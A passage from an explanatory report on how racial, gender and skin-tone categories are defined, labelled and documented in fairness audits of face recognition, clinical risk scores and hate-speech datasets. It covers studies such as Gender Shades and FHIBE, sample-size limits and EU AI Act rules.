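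The rule fails if annotators tend to mislabel the same people the software gets wrong. In the extreme case, the 200 people who move from A to B include all 100 members of A on whom the software fails. Group A then has a measured error rate of 0.4% and group B one of 11.6%, so the software appears to work better for group A when it actually works worse. Such an extreme overlap is unlikely in practice, but a milder one is plausible because a face that looks unusual for its category may lead both an annotator and a program to make mistakes.

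### Same names, different faces

Khan and Yun Fu tested how consistently four face datasets (BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW) apply the same racial categories. Researchers use all four to study bias in face software, and each sorts people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, with small differences in wording. Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each dataset to learn that dataset's way of assigning race, then had it label the faces in the other three.

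| Classifier trained on | Matches with its own dataset's labels | Matches with the other three, on average |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90% | 72% |
| FairFace | 86% | 81% |
| LAOFIW | 81% | 77% |
| RFW | 93% | 81% |

BFW's large drop may partly reflect its size. It has 20,000 photographs but only 800 people, so its classifier was trained on few different faces. Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third to test whether a shortage of faces explained the disagreements. For every dataset except LAOFIW, these three classifiers agreed with one another more than the classifiers trained on different datasets did, although each was trained on much less data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules about race. That is plausible, but the photographs within a dataset also share a style, which could make the three classifiers agree.

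The classifiers agreed most about Black faces, with an average kappa of 0.78, and least about White faces, with 0.62. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets agree on who is Black because they share a narrow stereotype. They collected photographs of eight ethnic groups by hand, two from each region the categories refer to, and measured how much the classifiers agreed about them.

| Region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
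|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the differences are large. An evaluation of "Black" faces may be a poor measure of how well a system works for Ethiopians if the dataset has few people who look like them. Khan and Fu suggest this could happen because most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa.

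Khan and Fu also found that, in the two datasets with several photographs per person, the classifiers kept disagreeing about the same people. Because the disagreements were not random, it is less safe to assume that labelling mistakes only shrink an error-rate gap. The study did not compare these gaps across the four datasets, so its results show that the groups differ but not how much a product's score would change.

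The method of labelling can also change which people an evaluation includes. Earlier researchers had studied gender bias in COCO, a popular collection of captioned photographs, by checking whether a caption mentioned a man or a woman. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, instead paid workers to label the people in the pictures. For 5,413 images that already had a gender label from their captions, the two methods agreed on 66.3% and contradicted each other on 1.4%. The team judged that the remaining 32.3% should not have a single gender label, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women, so these images dropped out of the evaluation.

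### Patients within one racial category

Hospitals use risk scores to predict which patients will become seriously ill. American researchers often check these scores for racial bias using four broad groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examines differences within these groups, using records of 418,000 visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. Patients there could describe themselves as "Asian" or more specifically as "Asian – Chinese", so the records could be divided into 26 finer groups.

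The team tested two scores already in medical use and three they trained themselves. The scores predicted whether a patient would need a hospital bed, whether the patient would die or need intensive care, and whether a patient sent home would return within 72 hours. The team judged each score by its false alarms, missed cases and two measures of how well it separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

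For the three scores it had trained, the team compared how much performance varied between the four broad groups with how much it varied, on average, between the finer groups within a broad group. It did this for each combination of three outcomes and four measures, which gave 12 comparisons. The variation within the broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12, and in some it was more than twice as large.

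Small groups can produce this pattern by chance because their error rates vary more. Movva and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with random samples of the broad groups, each the average size of the finer groups. The same 9 comparisons gave the same result.

Brazilian patients were among the clearest cases. The hospital's list put them under "White", but by one measure the scores worked worse for them than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Brazilians were less likely than other White patients to need a bed, and the model underestimated their risk, so it missed more of those who did need one. Checking White patients as one group would not have revealed this. It would also have relied on classifying Brazilians as White, which many of them might dispute, since Americans see some Brazilians as Black or mixed.

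Some of the variation arises because one of the team's measures tends to come out higher for any group in which more patients have the outcome, even if the score is useless. But a measure that doesn't have this property also differed between finer groups, though less consistently. A nurse's rating of how urgent a case was, one of the inputs, also predicted death or intensive care differently for different groups.

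Finer labels also raise a new problem because patients decide how much detail to give. Most White and Black patients named only the broad category. Black patients who named a more specific group, such as Cape Verdean, tended to have fewer existing illnesses, and Movva and colleagues suggest that more of them were immigrants. Those who answered only "Black" are therefore not representative of all the hospital's Black patients. All the data come from Boston, so a hospital elsewhere might find different groups at a disadvantage.

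### Skin type and gender together

An evaluator can also miss a problem by examining categories one at a time. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' gender classifiers in 2017 on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. A dermatologist had made the final decision on each person's skin type. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender each classifier got wrong.

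| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, and nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. An evaluator who split the results by skin type alone would have concluded only that it did badly on darker-skinned people. Its developers would have needed results split by both skin type and gender to know which group it was failing on.

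Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six skin types in their labels into two because anyone judging skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They also chose parliaments from Nordic and African countries to make the contrast between lighter and darker skin clearer. These choices were sensible for finding out whether there was a problem, but they make the results less informative about people with skin tones in between, including many in Latin America and South Asia.

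The European photographs tended to be of better quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, high-quality pictures of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's classifier made errors there only on darker-skinned women, labelling 23.8% of them male. This doesn't prove that skin was the cause, because, as Buolamwini and Gebru point out, darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

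### People whom "male" and "female" leave out

A gender classifier with only two options can't correctly classify a non-binary person, and the error goes unrecorded if the evaluation uses the same two options. For *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They ran the photographs through classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

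| Hashtag | Average share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% |
| #man | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% |

The zero follows from the list of options and isn't a measurement, but including it lowers the average accuracy from 88%, over the four hashtags that fit the two options, to 51% over all seven. An evaluator who dropped the photographs that fit neither label would report 88%, and readers would not know that anyone had been left out.

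Trans men and women can also disappear from the results when they are counted within larger groups. If one man in every hundred in a test set were trans, these error rates would lower the accuracy for men only from 97.6% to 97.3%. The source of the labels matters even more. If annotators who saw only the photographs had labeled the same trans men "female" as the software did, the software would have scored 100% on trans men with the same answers.

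The hashtags are imperfect labels too. A trans man may use #man, and people who post under #transman may not be typical of trans men. But the 27-point gap between #man and #transman was too large for a few misleading hashtags to explain. The team also suggested that the companies' training data lacked trans people, but this is a guess because they had no access to that data.

### Results for newer systems

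The companies have since changed these products, so the figures from 2017 and 2019 no longer describe them. Recent tests of newer systems still find gaps, and the size of a gap still depends on how the tester divides people into categories.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four general-purpose models that accept images, sound and text. One task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, was right 90% of the time. The table shows its results with the same answers grouped in three ways.

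| Grouping | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, 88.5% | Men, 91.5% | 3.0 points |
| Race | Asian, 85.6% | White, 93.0% | 7.4 points |
| Race and gender | Asian women, 80.1% | Black women and White men, 94.5% | 14.4 points |

The photographs and race labels came from BFW, the dataset whose classifier did worst at predicting other datasets' labels. But in Khan and Fu's test, the classifiers agreed well about BFW's Asian faces, so the low score for Asian women is less doubtful than a low score for White faces would have been. BFW's "Asian" category also combines groups such as Korean and Filipino women, so the group with the lowest score may be a subgroup of Asian women.

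Recognising gender from a picture was easier. Elobaid found accuracies of 94% or more in all but one of the image tests. But these tests also had only two gender options and no separate results for trans people, so they can't show whether the problems found with the Instagram photographs have gone away.

Which group a gap favors can also depend on the model. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 2,000 FairFace pictures, split evenly across seven racial groups and two genders, to compare two families of models that differ in how they generate text. When the researchers cropped the pictures tightly around the face, one family was more accurate on women and the other on men. The researchers treat FairFace's race labels as ascribed by others, not as facts about identity.

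Xiang and colleagues' 2025 dataset, in which people described themselves, also recorded physical details such as hair. According to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, tests using the dataset showed that vision-language models often associate long hair with "she", and that models performed worse on older people. If the dataset had recorded only race and gender, evaluators might have seen that a model misjudged some women without noticing that those women had short hair.

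Specialised face recognition software also still performs differently across demographic groups. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that these differences persisted in the latest tests by NIST, the US standards institute, although the leading companies had changed. In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate warned that software for searching stored images was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some investigators did not know they needed to make further enquiries before acting on a match. "Ethnic minorities" is a very coarse category. It is enough to show that officers should be careful, but a Bangladeshi or Nigerian Londoner cannot learn from it how great their own risk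 is.

### What crude categories can still find

Crude categories have exposed serious problems, so evaluators need not wait for perfect ones. Gender Shades used only two skin groups and two genders, and it found gaps in commercial systems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the companies named in that study then updated their systems and greatly reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Khan and Fu, who criticise racial categories at length, also credit audits with bringing racial disparities to light.

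The arithmetic supports this defence. If software makes errors on 5% of White people, 5% of East Asian people and 5% of South Asian people, merging the last two groups still gives 5%. Merging groups with equal error rates can't create a gap, and neither can random labelling mistakes. So if a crude evaluation finds a gap too large to be chance, at least some people in the worse-off group are very probably getting worse results.

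But a crude evaluation that finds no gap is weak evidence that everyone gets equal treatment, as the first example showed. In Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru describe a 2012 study that used the categories "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" and concluded that ethnicity had no effect on gender classification. They also mention a NIST report that used people's country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, though none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Neither test could have revealed the disparities that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

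A developer should be more suspicious of a crude category when an evaluation finds no disparity. A finding of no difference between White and Asian users should come with a note on who counted as Asian and how many people of each background were tested.

### When a group becomes too small

The practitioners who defended short lists of categories were right that small groups give unreliable error rates. An evaluator needs more people to detect a smaller gap in error rates between groups. The table gives the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance threshold.

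| True error rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 14% | 160 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,100 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 |

The 200 South Asian faces in the first example are enough to detect a gap of 9 points if there are at least as many White faces, but far too few to detect a gap of 3 points. If the evaluator had only 20 South Asian faces and the software failed on three of them, the measured error rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

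The same reasoning applies to real results. Elobaid used 120 samples for each combination of race and gender, which is enough to be fairly confident that Gemini did worse on Asian women than on White men. The 4-point gap between Black men (87.5%) and White women (91.5%) could easily be chance. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned women in the South African parliament, but there were only about 27 of them, so its true error rate for that group could have been as high as 10%. The finding about darker-skinned women in the same parliament is much more reliable, because there were about 150 of them and the error rate was high.

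Using many groups also makes it easier to mistake chance for a real difference. Suppose software has a true error rate of 10% for everyone, and an evaluator divides 1,000 people into 20 groups of 50. By chance alone, the worst group will typically have an error rate of about 18% and the best about 2%. An evaluator who compared only these two would report a large gap where none exists. Movva and colleagues guarded against this by requiring stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grew, and by shrinking the broad groups.

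Sometimes a dataset has too few images to support finer categories. Zhao and colleagues found that only 226 of 15,762 COCO images were of darker-skinned women. They merged six skin types into two, as Gender Shades had done, and the two darkest of the six together made up less than 4% of the people. If they had kept all six types, some combinations of skin type and gender would have had too few images for a useful comparison.

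Merging is reasonable in such cases, but the evaluator should combine groups that are likely to get similar results from the system. For a camera, two groups with similar skin tones may belong together even if they come from different continents. Rates of illness may matter more for a hospital's risk score, and how employers treat the groups may matter more for software that screens job applicants.

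An evaluator who records detailed categories can merge them later and still report how many people were in each, but can't split a broad category such as "Asian" without going back to the people or guessing from their faces. If a group is too small to assess, the evaluator should report that the system's performance for that group is unknown, and find more people to include.

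## Proposals for defining, collecting and documenting the labels

An evaluator can't sensibly split or merge racial groups without knowing how people ended up in them. The makers of face databases are best placed to record this, and Scheuerman and colleagues gave them five recommendations at the end of a 2020 audit of the databases. Several of these ideas have since been seriously tried, most fully in the dataset Sony AI released in 2025.

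### Five recommendations for dataset makers

Two of the recommendations concern documentation. Dataset makers should explain which races and genders they included, how they defined them, and how annotators assigned them. If annotators worked from photographs, the makers should say what led the annotators to label someone "woman". The makers should also read theories of race and gender as part of their research, and explain the compromises they made.

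Makers should describe their own positionality and that of their annotators, including training, relevant expertise and, if people are willing, race and gender. Scheuerman and colleagues oppose compulsory disclosure, which can put researchers from marginalised groups at risk. Readers also sometimes take work on identity less seriously when its author belongs to the group concerned. Positionality statements have limited uses, too. If a team writes that its members are White Americans, readers know where to look for blind spots but not how the team labelled Egyptian Americans. A team with room for only one paragraph would do better to define its categories.

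The third recommendation is to revise or retract old datasets. Outsiders who revise a dataset can rarely reach the people in the pictures, so they will still be labelling appearances. They could at least record what they see, such as long hair or makeup, instead of guessing gender. Scheuerman and colleagues also want the field to treat a retraction as a contribution rather than a failure. But Xiang and colleagues, who built Sony's dataset, found that the makers of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them, typically without saying why. Other teams therefore learned little about which labels or images to avoid.

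The fourth proposal is to look for aspects of identity that a photograph doesn't show, mainly by asking people about themselves in a studio or a survey. Scheuerman tried a version of this in 2019 with the Instagram hashtags. The 2020 paper concedes that it may be impossible to gather enough images this way, and that people's answers may be too varied for software to use.

The last proposal is to write licences that specify which identity-related uses are acceptable. One of the 92 databases, the Iranian Face Database, already had special terms for its images of women. Licences also give database makers a list of users to notify about corrections and withdrawals. Makers who are unsure which uses to forbid can ask groups that represent the people affected.

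Dataset licences do little to address the fear that race labels will help governments track minorities. The Chinese government has used face software trained to pick out people who look Uyghur, a mostly Muslim minority, and a dataset's terms of use will not deter a state willing to do that. Training such software requires many faces labelled by ethnicity, so dataset makers can reduce the risk more effectively by publishing only a small test set, or by keeping the labels private and running the tests themselves.

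### Datasheets and data statements

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for documenting datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets in 2018. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a datasheet has more than fifty questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains, how people should use it and who maintains it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text datasets the same year. These cover the variety of language and the backgrounds of speakers and annotators. The dataset nutrition label summarises a dataset's statistics, such as how often each value appears.

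Users would learn from a data statement for the 10,000 posts in the first example that the posts were in American English and that, say, none of the annotators was a lesbian. They might then suspect a problem with reclaimed slurs, but they would still need the annotation guidelines to see what the company had told annotators to do with "dyke".

People do write these documents, sometimes for datasets they didn't make. By 2022, researchers had written datasheets for a collection of chest X-rays and a collection of books, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had opened a track for papers about datasets. But full datasheets take so long to write that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides them for only the three most popular of the 226 datasets in its survey. It describes every dataset in a shorter "data brief", which covers the dataset's purpose, its sensitive features and how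 they were labelled.

There is less evidence that people read the documentation, as the continued use of the sex column in German Credit showed. In 2020, the BUPT face datasets were presented as only the second resource for face analysis with race labels, when at least four others existed. A warning in the file that researchers download would be harder to overlook than a separate document.

Documentation can also become a formality. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* by Hutiri and Hoag (2025) is one of the more thorough datasheets. It gives the source of every label in Sony's FHIBE dataset, even the weather in the picture. Yet one answer lists "gender identity" and "biological sex" among the details that the people pictured reported, while others list only pronouns, which Sony's team had chosen as less sensitive. Anyone can resolve this small inconsistency by opening the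 data, but a datasheet should make that unnecessary.

A bigger weakness is that the form covers how a dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups or genders, but not where those categories came from. Hutiri and Hoag refer readers to two papers for the reasons behind the categories. A team could answer every question honestly without mentioning which country's idea of race it had used. Adding a question about the origin of the categories would fix this.

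### Borrowing from archives

Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued in *Lessons from Archives* (2020) that machine learning could learn from archivists, who have long collected records about people. Machine learning teams often take whatever data is easy to get. An archive usually begins with a mission statement and a written policy on what to collect, and its staff follow a professional code of ethics. Some communities run their own archives and decide how to describe themselves. A team that built a face dataset this way would write down whom it meant to represent before collecting any pictures, and a curator would remain responsible for the labels afterwards. Jo and Gebru argued by analogy and did not test whether datasets built this way are better.

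Archivists have also left people out. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) worked with about 10,000 wills from the Dutch East India Company, a trading company that ruled parts of Asia. In the nineteenth century, Dutch archivists made an index of the people who made the wills, but they listed only European men, even where a husband and wife had made a will together. In one will, a bookkeeper named Thiberius Domingo freed two enslaved people, Poedak and Bermoela, on condition that they become Christians, but the index would not have helped someone tracing Poedak's life.

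The team drew up a new scheme for labelling the people, places and organisations in the wills. They then published 68,429 annotations that others can use to train software to find these mentions, including those of people left out of the index. The new scheme usefully corrects a biased one, but only for people who were recorded. The wills describe enslaved people as their owners saw them, and new labels can't add what the enslaved people would have said about themselves.

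*Situated Data, Situated Systems*, by Lucy Havens and colleagues, sets out a procedure for work on texts like these. Researchers first list everyone with a stake in the data: themselves, the people who wrote the texts, the institution that holds them, the people described and the likely users. They then work with representatives of each group, starting with the least powerful, and ask who is missing from the data and who could benefit from the research. If they can't reach someone, they write a "data biography" of who collected the data, when, where, how and why. They also define the kind of bias they are studying and carry out the technical work alongside these steps.

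The team applied the procedure to an archive's catalogue descriptions. Many people described in a catalogue are dead, so the data biography is often the only option. In later annotation work on these descriptions, Havens and colleagues labelled types of gender-biased language and let annotators record a person's gender as unknown. Allowing an "unknown" label takes almost no extra work, but most of the face databases in the 2020 audit lacked one. The full procedure takes far more work, and the 2020 paper describes work in progress, so it doesn't show that consulting all five groups improves the labels.

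### Asking people about themselves

FHIBE is the largest test so far of whether a company can follow most of this advice at once. Sony paid data vendors to recruit adults who would submit photographs of themselves. Participants had to pass a short English test and sign a consent form that warned of risks such as deepfakes. They then described themselves and the scene. They chose their pronouns from six categories and their ancestry from 20 subregions in five parts of the world. They could pick several, write in their own answer, or decline to give their pronouns or subregion.

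Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then removes their pictures, tells everyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete the old version, and tries to find replacements. It can't undo research that others have already done with the pictures.

The vendors delivered 28,703 images at an average of $10.75 each, and Sony kept 10,318. Problems with consent or copyright forms accounted for 5,855 of the rejected images. Legal advice, quality checks and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 for each image in the final dataset, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it. Taking images from the web costs almost nothing by comparison. At $10.75 each, a million training images would cost nearly $11 million even if the team rejected none of them. The method is affordable for test sets, which can be small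 and shared by many developers, but much less so for training data.

Generous pay also attracted fraud. Vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit people, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit a stranger's photograph and claim to be that person. Self-reported labels for such photographs are no better than guesses. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining subjects. They found 14 of them online, removed those as well, and estimated from this that about 3.5% of subjects were suspicious.

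The detailed labels helped the team explain errors. Face-matching software was less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the team traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer could therefore improve how the software handles changes in hairstyle without collecting more women's faces. Software that finds people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. Skin tone made no significant difference in the FHIBE images where most of the body was visible. Without pose labels, a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions about bias from the two datasets.

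FHIBE is less useful for studying small groups. Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 combinations, with a median of nine images each. It is also a poor sample of Americans. Only 6% of the images come from North America, and residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part, presumably because of those states' privacy laws.

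Sony's licence puts the fifth recommendation into practice. Users may not infer the race or gender of anyone pictured, or use the dataset to evaluate software that sorts people by biometric traits. These terms protect the participants, but they also appear to rule out some useful audits, such as a repeat of Gender Shades, which tested that kind of software. An American auditor who used participants' ancestry to work out which of them were Black would probably break the terms too.

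The main objection to self-identification is that it may miss what observers see. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, suggest that developers use self-reported labels to learn how a system treats people of a given identity, and observers' labels to learn how it treats people who look a certain way.

A dataset can include both participants' own answers and other people's. FHIBE does so for visible traits such as hair type and apparent skin tone, where a checker who disagreed with the participant could add a second answer without deleting the first. It has no second answer for ancestry or pronouns. Adding one would mean asking strangers to guess, which the team wanted to avoid because wrong guesses can hurt people. That is a good reason not to guess casually, but a study of discrimination needs strangers' guesses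 as data, and researchers could ask participants to agree to them in the consent form.

### Skin tone as a substitute for race

Many dataset makers avoid racial labels by recording skin tone, usually on the Fitzpatrick scale. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed it in the 1970s to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet light. Doctors considered a patient's hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as their skin. The scale originally had four types, meant for White patients, and later gained two more for people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics say it still has too few options for darker skin. Annotators who have only a photograph can't ask about sunburn, so in practice they use the scale to classify skin by colour alone, which it was not designed for.

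In 2022 Google released an alternative with ten shades, designed with the sociologist Ellis Monk, who studies discrimination by skin tone. Using ten shades is a compromise, because people struggle to tell apart the shades on finer scales, such as an older one with 36.

Schumann and colleagues, a team from Google that included Monk, tested the scale on pictures of 19 people in good and bad lighting. Monk decided the intended shade for each person. Annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines then labelled the pictures, five from each country per picture. Agreement within each country was between 0.86 and 0.94, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and near misses count as partial agreement. The median answer from all 25 annotators was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

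These are good results, though the test was lenient. A margin of one shade either way covers three of the ten options, and the answers counted as correct came from the scale's designer. Sony's check of FHIBE's skin tone labels found much lower agreement, but it used a different scale and measure, so the two results don't show which scale is better.

Annotators' answers also varied with where they lived. In a smaller test with ten professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one person in the pictures a shade from 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. This example is weak evidence by itself, because the two groups differed significantly on three images, and chance would produce nearly two such differences if the team compared about 36 images, as the design suggests. The larger study also found regional differences in the labels, both for the 19 people and for 86,809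 faces from the web. But with that many faces, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

The team recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. They think five are enough if the lighting is good. They also found in a pilot that the choice of experts matters. Dermatologists tried to work out the colour of skin hidden under clothing, as they would with a patient, while photographers judged what they could see and allowed for the lighting.

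In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared the two scales. They had 165 Americans mark the skin tone of people in pictures on a continuous line, with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk shades printed beneath it. The choice of scale did not significantly affect how well annotators agreed, but they agreed more on pictures of faces than on close-ups of skin. That could be because a face provides more information, but the researchers also suspect that annotators were reading race from the face and adjusting the skin tone to match. If so, part of the higher agreement comes from judgements of race, which skin tone labels are meant to avoid.

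The study found no significant effect of annotators' own skin tone, but only about 11 of the 165 annotators were Black, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Racial categories also reappear in skin-tone labels. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that had labelled skin tone. Four used racial terms as the options, including "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks" in one paper and "Asian-skin" in another. Only nine of the 50 described their procedure in detail, analysed annotators' uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone. Replacing race with skin tone had evidently not made researchers document their labels better.

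Auditors who use skin tone alone can also miss disparities. In FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found much larger performance gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either one. Smaller groups produce larger gaps by chance, so the size of this difference is uncertain. But face shape and hair could plausibly cause errors as well as colour. An auditor therefore can't determine from skin tone labels alone whether a system treats Black people fairly.

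A more radical proposal does without categories. In *A View From Somewhere* (2023), annotators judged how similar faces looked, and a model learned from their judgements. The researchers could then build classifiers for facial attributes without asking annotators to name any. However, they had used demographic labels, partly guessed by software, to choose a varied set of faces. Benthall and Haynes' plan to replace race with measures of segregation has a similar difficulty.

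### What European law allows

EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, but not gender, as a "special category" of data, which organisations may use only on specific grounds. Dataset makers in Europe often say that privacy law stops them from recording race, but explicit consent is one of those grounds, and FHIBE relied on it to include people in Europe.

The EU's AI Act now provides another ground. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception, now in a new Article 4a, had been open only to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers and deployers of other AI systems may now use it too, subject to strict safeguards.

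The processing must be "strictly necessary". According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider of a high-risk system must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once the bias is corrected. A company can record applicants' race to check whether its hiring software rejects more Black applicants, but it can't keep the records for other projects. The duty to delete makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test later, but it doesn't cover the label definitions and instructions. These contain no personal data, so a company can keep and publish them.

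European data protection authorities supported the aim of the wider exception when it was still a proposal, but warned that it must not weaken people's privacy rights, according to Mondaq.

Article 5 of the act separately bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by race, religion or sexual orientation, among other things. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a team may have annotators label faces by race to test software for bias. For many collections taken from the web, however, it is doubtful that the pictures were lawfully acquired. The ban also exempts categorising biometric data in law enforcement, so people who worry about police use of race labels can't rely on it.

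None of these rules requires anyone to explain what a racial category means. The closest requirement is that makers of high-risk systems describe their data, including labelling procedures, in technical documents for regulators. The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Once the rules apply, a company might still satisfy this requirement by writing that three annotators labelled each face and the majority decided.

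### A sample guideline entry

The two entries below are illustrations and do not come from a real project. Suppose a company wants to test face-matching software in the United States and has only photographs. Its original instruction might be:

> Race: choose White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Other.

After the changes, the entry for one of the labels might read:

> **White (perceived).** Choose this label if you think most people in the United States today would see this person as White. Don't try to guess how the person identifies. Our list follows the US government's 2024 standards, which have a separate "Middle Eastern or North African" option. The 1997 standards counted people with roots in that region as White. "White" has no fixed set of features. American courts once used it to decide who could become a citizen, and their reasons changed from case to case. If you are unsure, choose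 every label that fits, or "can't tell", and add a note. We keep all answers and do not reject work because annotators disagree. We use these labels to compare error rates between groups, and nobody may use them to identify or track a person.

The new entry takes perhaps a minute to read. Annotators learn from it whose judgement to imitate and how to label a face that might be Egyptian, and later users learn why the labels may not match those in an older dataset. The background note has the least certain effect of any part. It might make annotators more willing to choose "can't tell", or it might make no difference. The company could test this by omitting the note for half of the annotators.

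Better wording won't make the task easy, because annotators can't find the answer in some photographs. If many annotators choose "can't tell", the company will have fewer labelled faces, and it will know that it should have asked the people photographed.

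## Proposals for choosing and instructing annotators

Annotators differ in what they know, which can affect how they apply even a careful definition of "White" or "hateful". Some researchers have tried to put more social theory into the instructions. Others have changed who does the labelling, or asked annotators to think about their own position before they start.

### A checklist from critical race theory

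Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, made an early attempt to turn theory into instructions. They took a list by Peggy McIntosh, an American women's studies scholar, of everyday advantages that White people have and seldom notice, such as safety and being listened to, and reversed those advantages. For example, because White people can usually count on being listened to, one of the 11 criteria for an offensive tweet is that it "seeks to silence a minority". Others cover slurs, negative stereotypes, unfounded criticism of a minority, and support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. A tweet generally had to meet only one criterion to count as offensive.

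Annotators could use the checklist to flag a hostile tweet that contained no slur. But Waseem and Hovy took some criteria from "common sense" and did not say which, so readers can't trace each one to its source. Several criteria also leave the hardest judgment to the annotator, who must, for example, already know the facts to decide whether criticism of a minority is well founded. The rule on slurs makes no exception for people who have reclaimed them.

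Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither, and a 25-year-old student of gender studies reviewed their work. Agreement was high (kappa = 0.84), but she was checking existing labels, so two people labelling the tweets separately would probably have agreed less. Most disagreements were about sexism. One tweet told Kat, a contestant on an Australian cooking show, that the other contestants had fought hard too. Waseem and Hovy thought it singled out a woman, while the student thought it was about effort.

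The choice of tweets caused more problems than the criteria. Nine accounts wrote all 1,972 racist tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that one account wrote 99% of them and that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets may learn to recognise a few people's habits instead of racism or sexism. Waseem and Hovy had searched for phrases such as "islam terrorism", so the racist tweets were mostly about Muslims and Jews. Fragments of the word "Islam" became some of their classifier's strongest signs of racism, so it could wrongly label a Muslim's tweets about her own faith as racist.

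Later researchers also criticized the dataset for not distinguishing hate speech from merely offensive language. It was one of the five datasets in which Davidson and colleagues found bias against African American English. These problems do not show that critical race theory was a bad source for the criteria. But an annotator can apply good criteria correctly and still produce a poor dataset if someone else has chosen a narrow set of tweets.

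In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem compared annotations by feminist and anti-racist activists with those by crowdworkers. The activists labelled fewer tweets as hate speech.

### Local readers of young Chicagoans' posts

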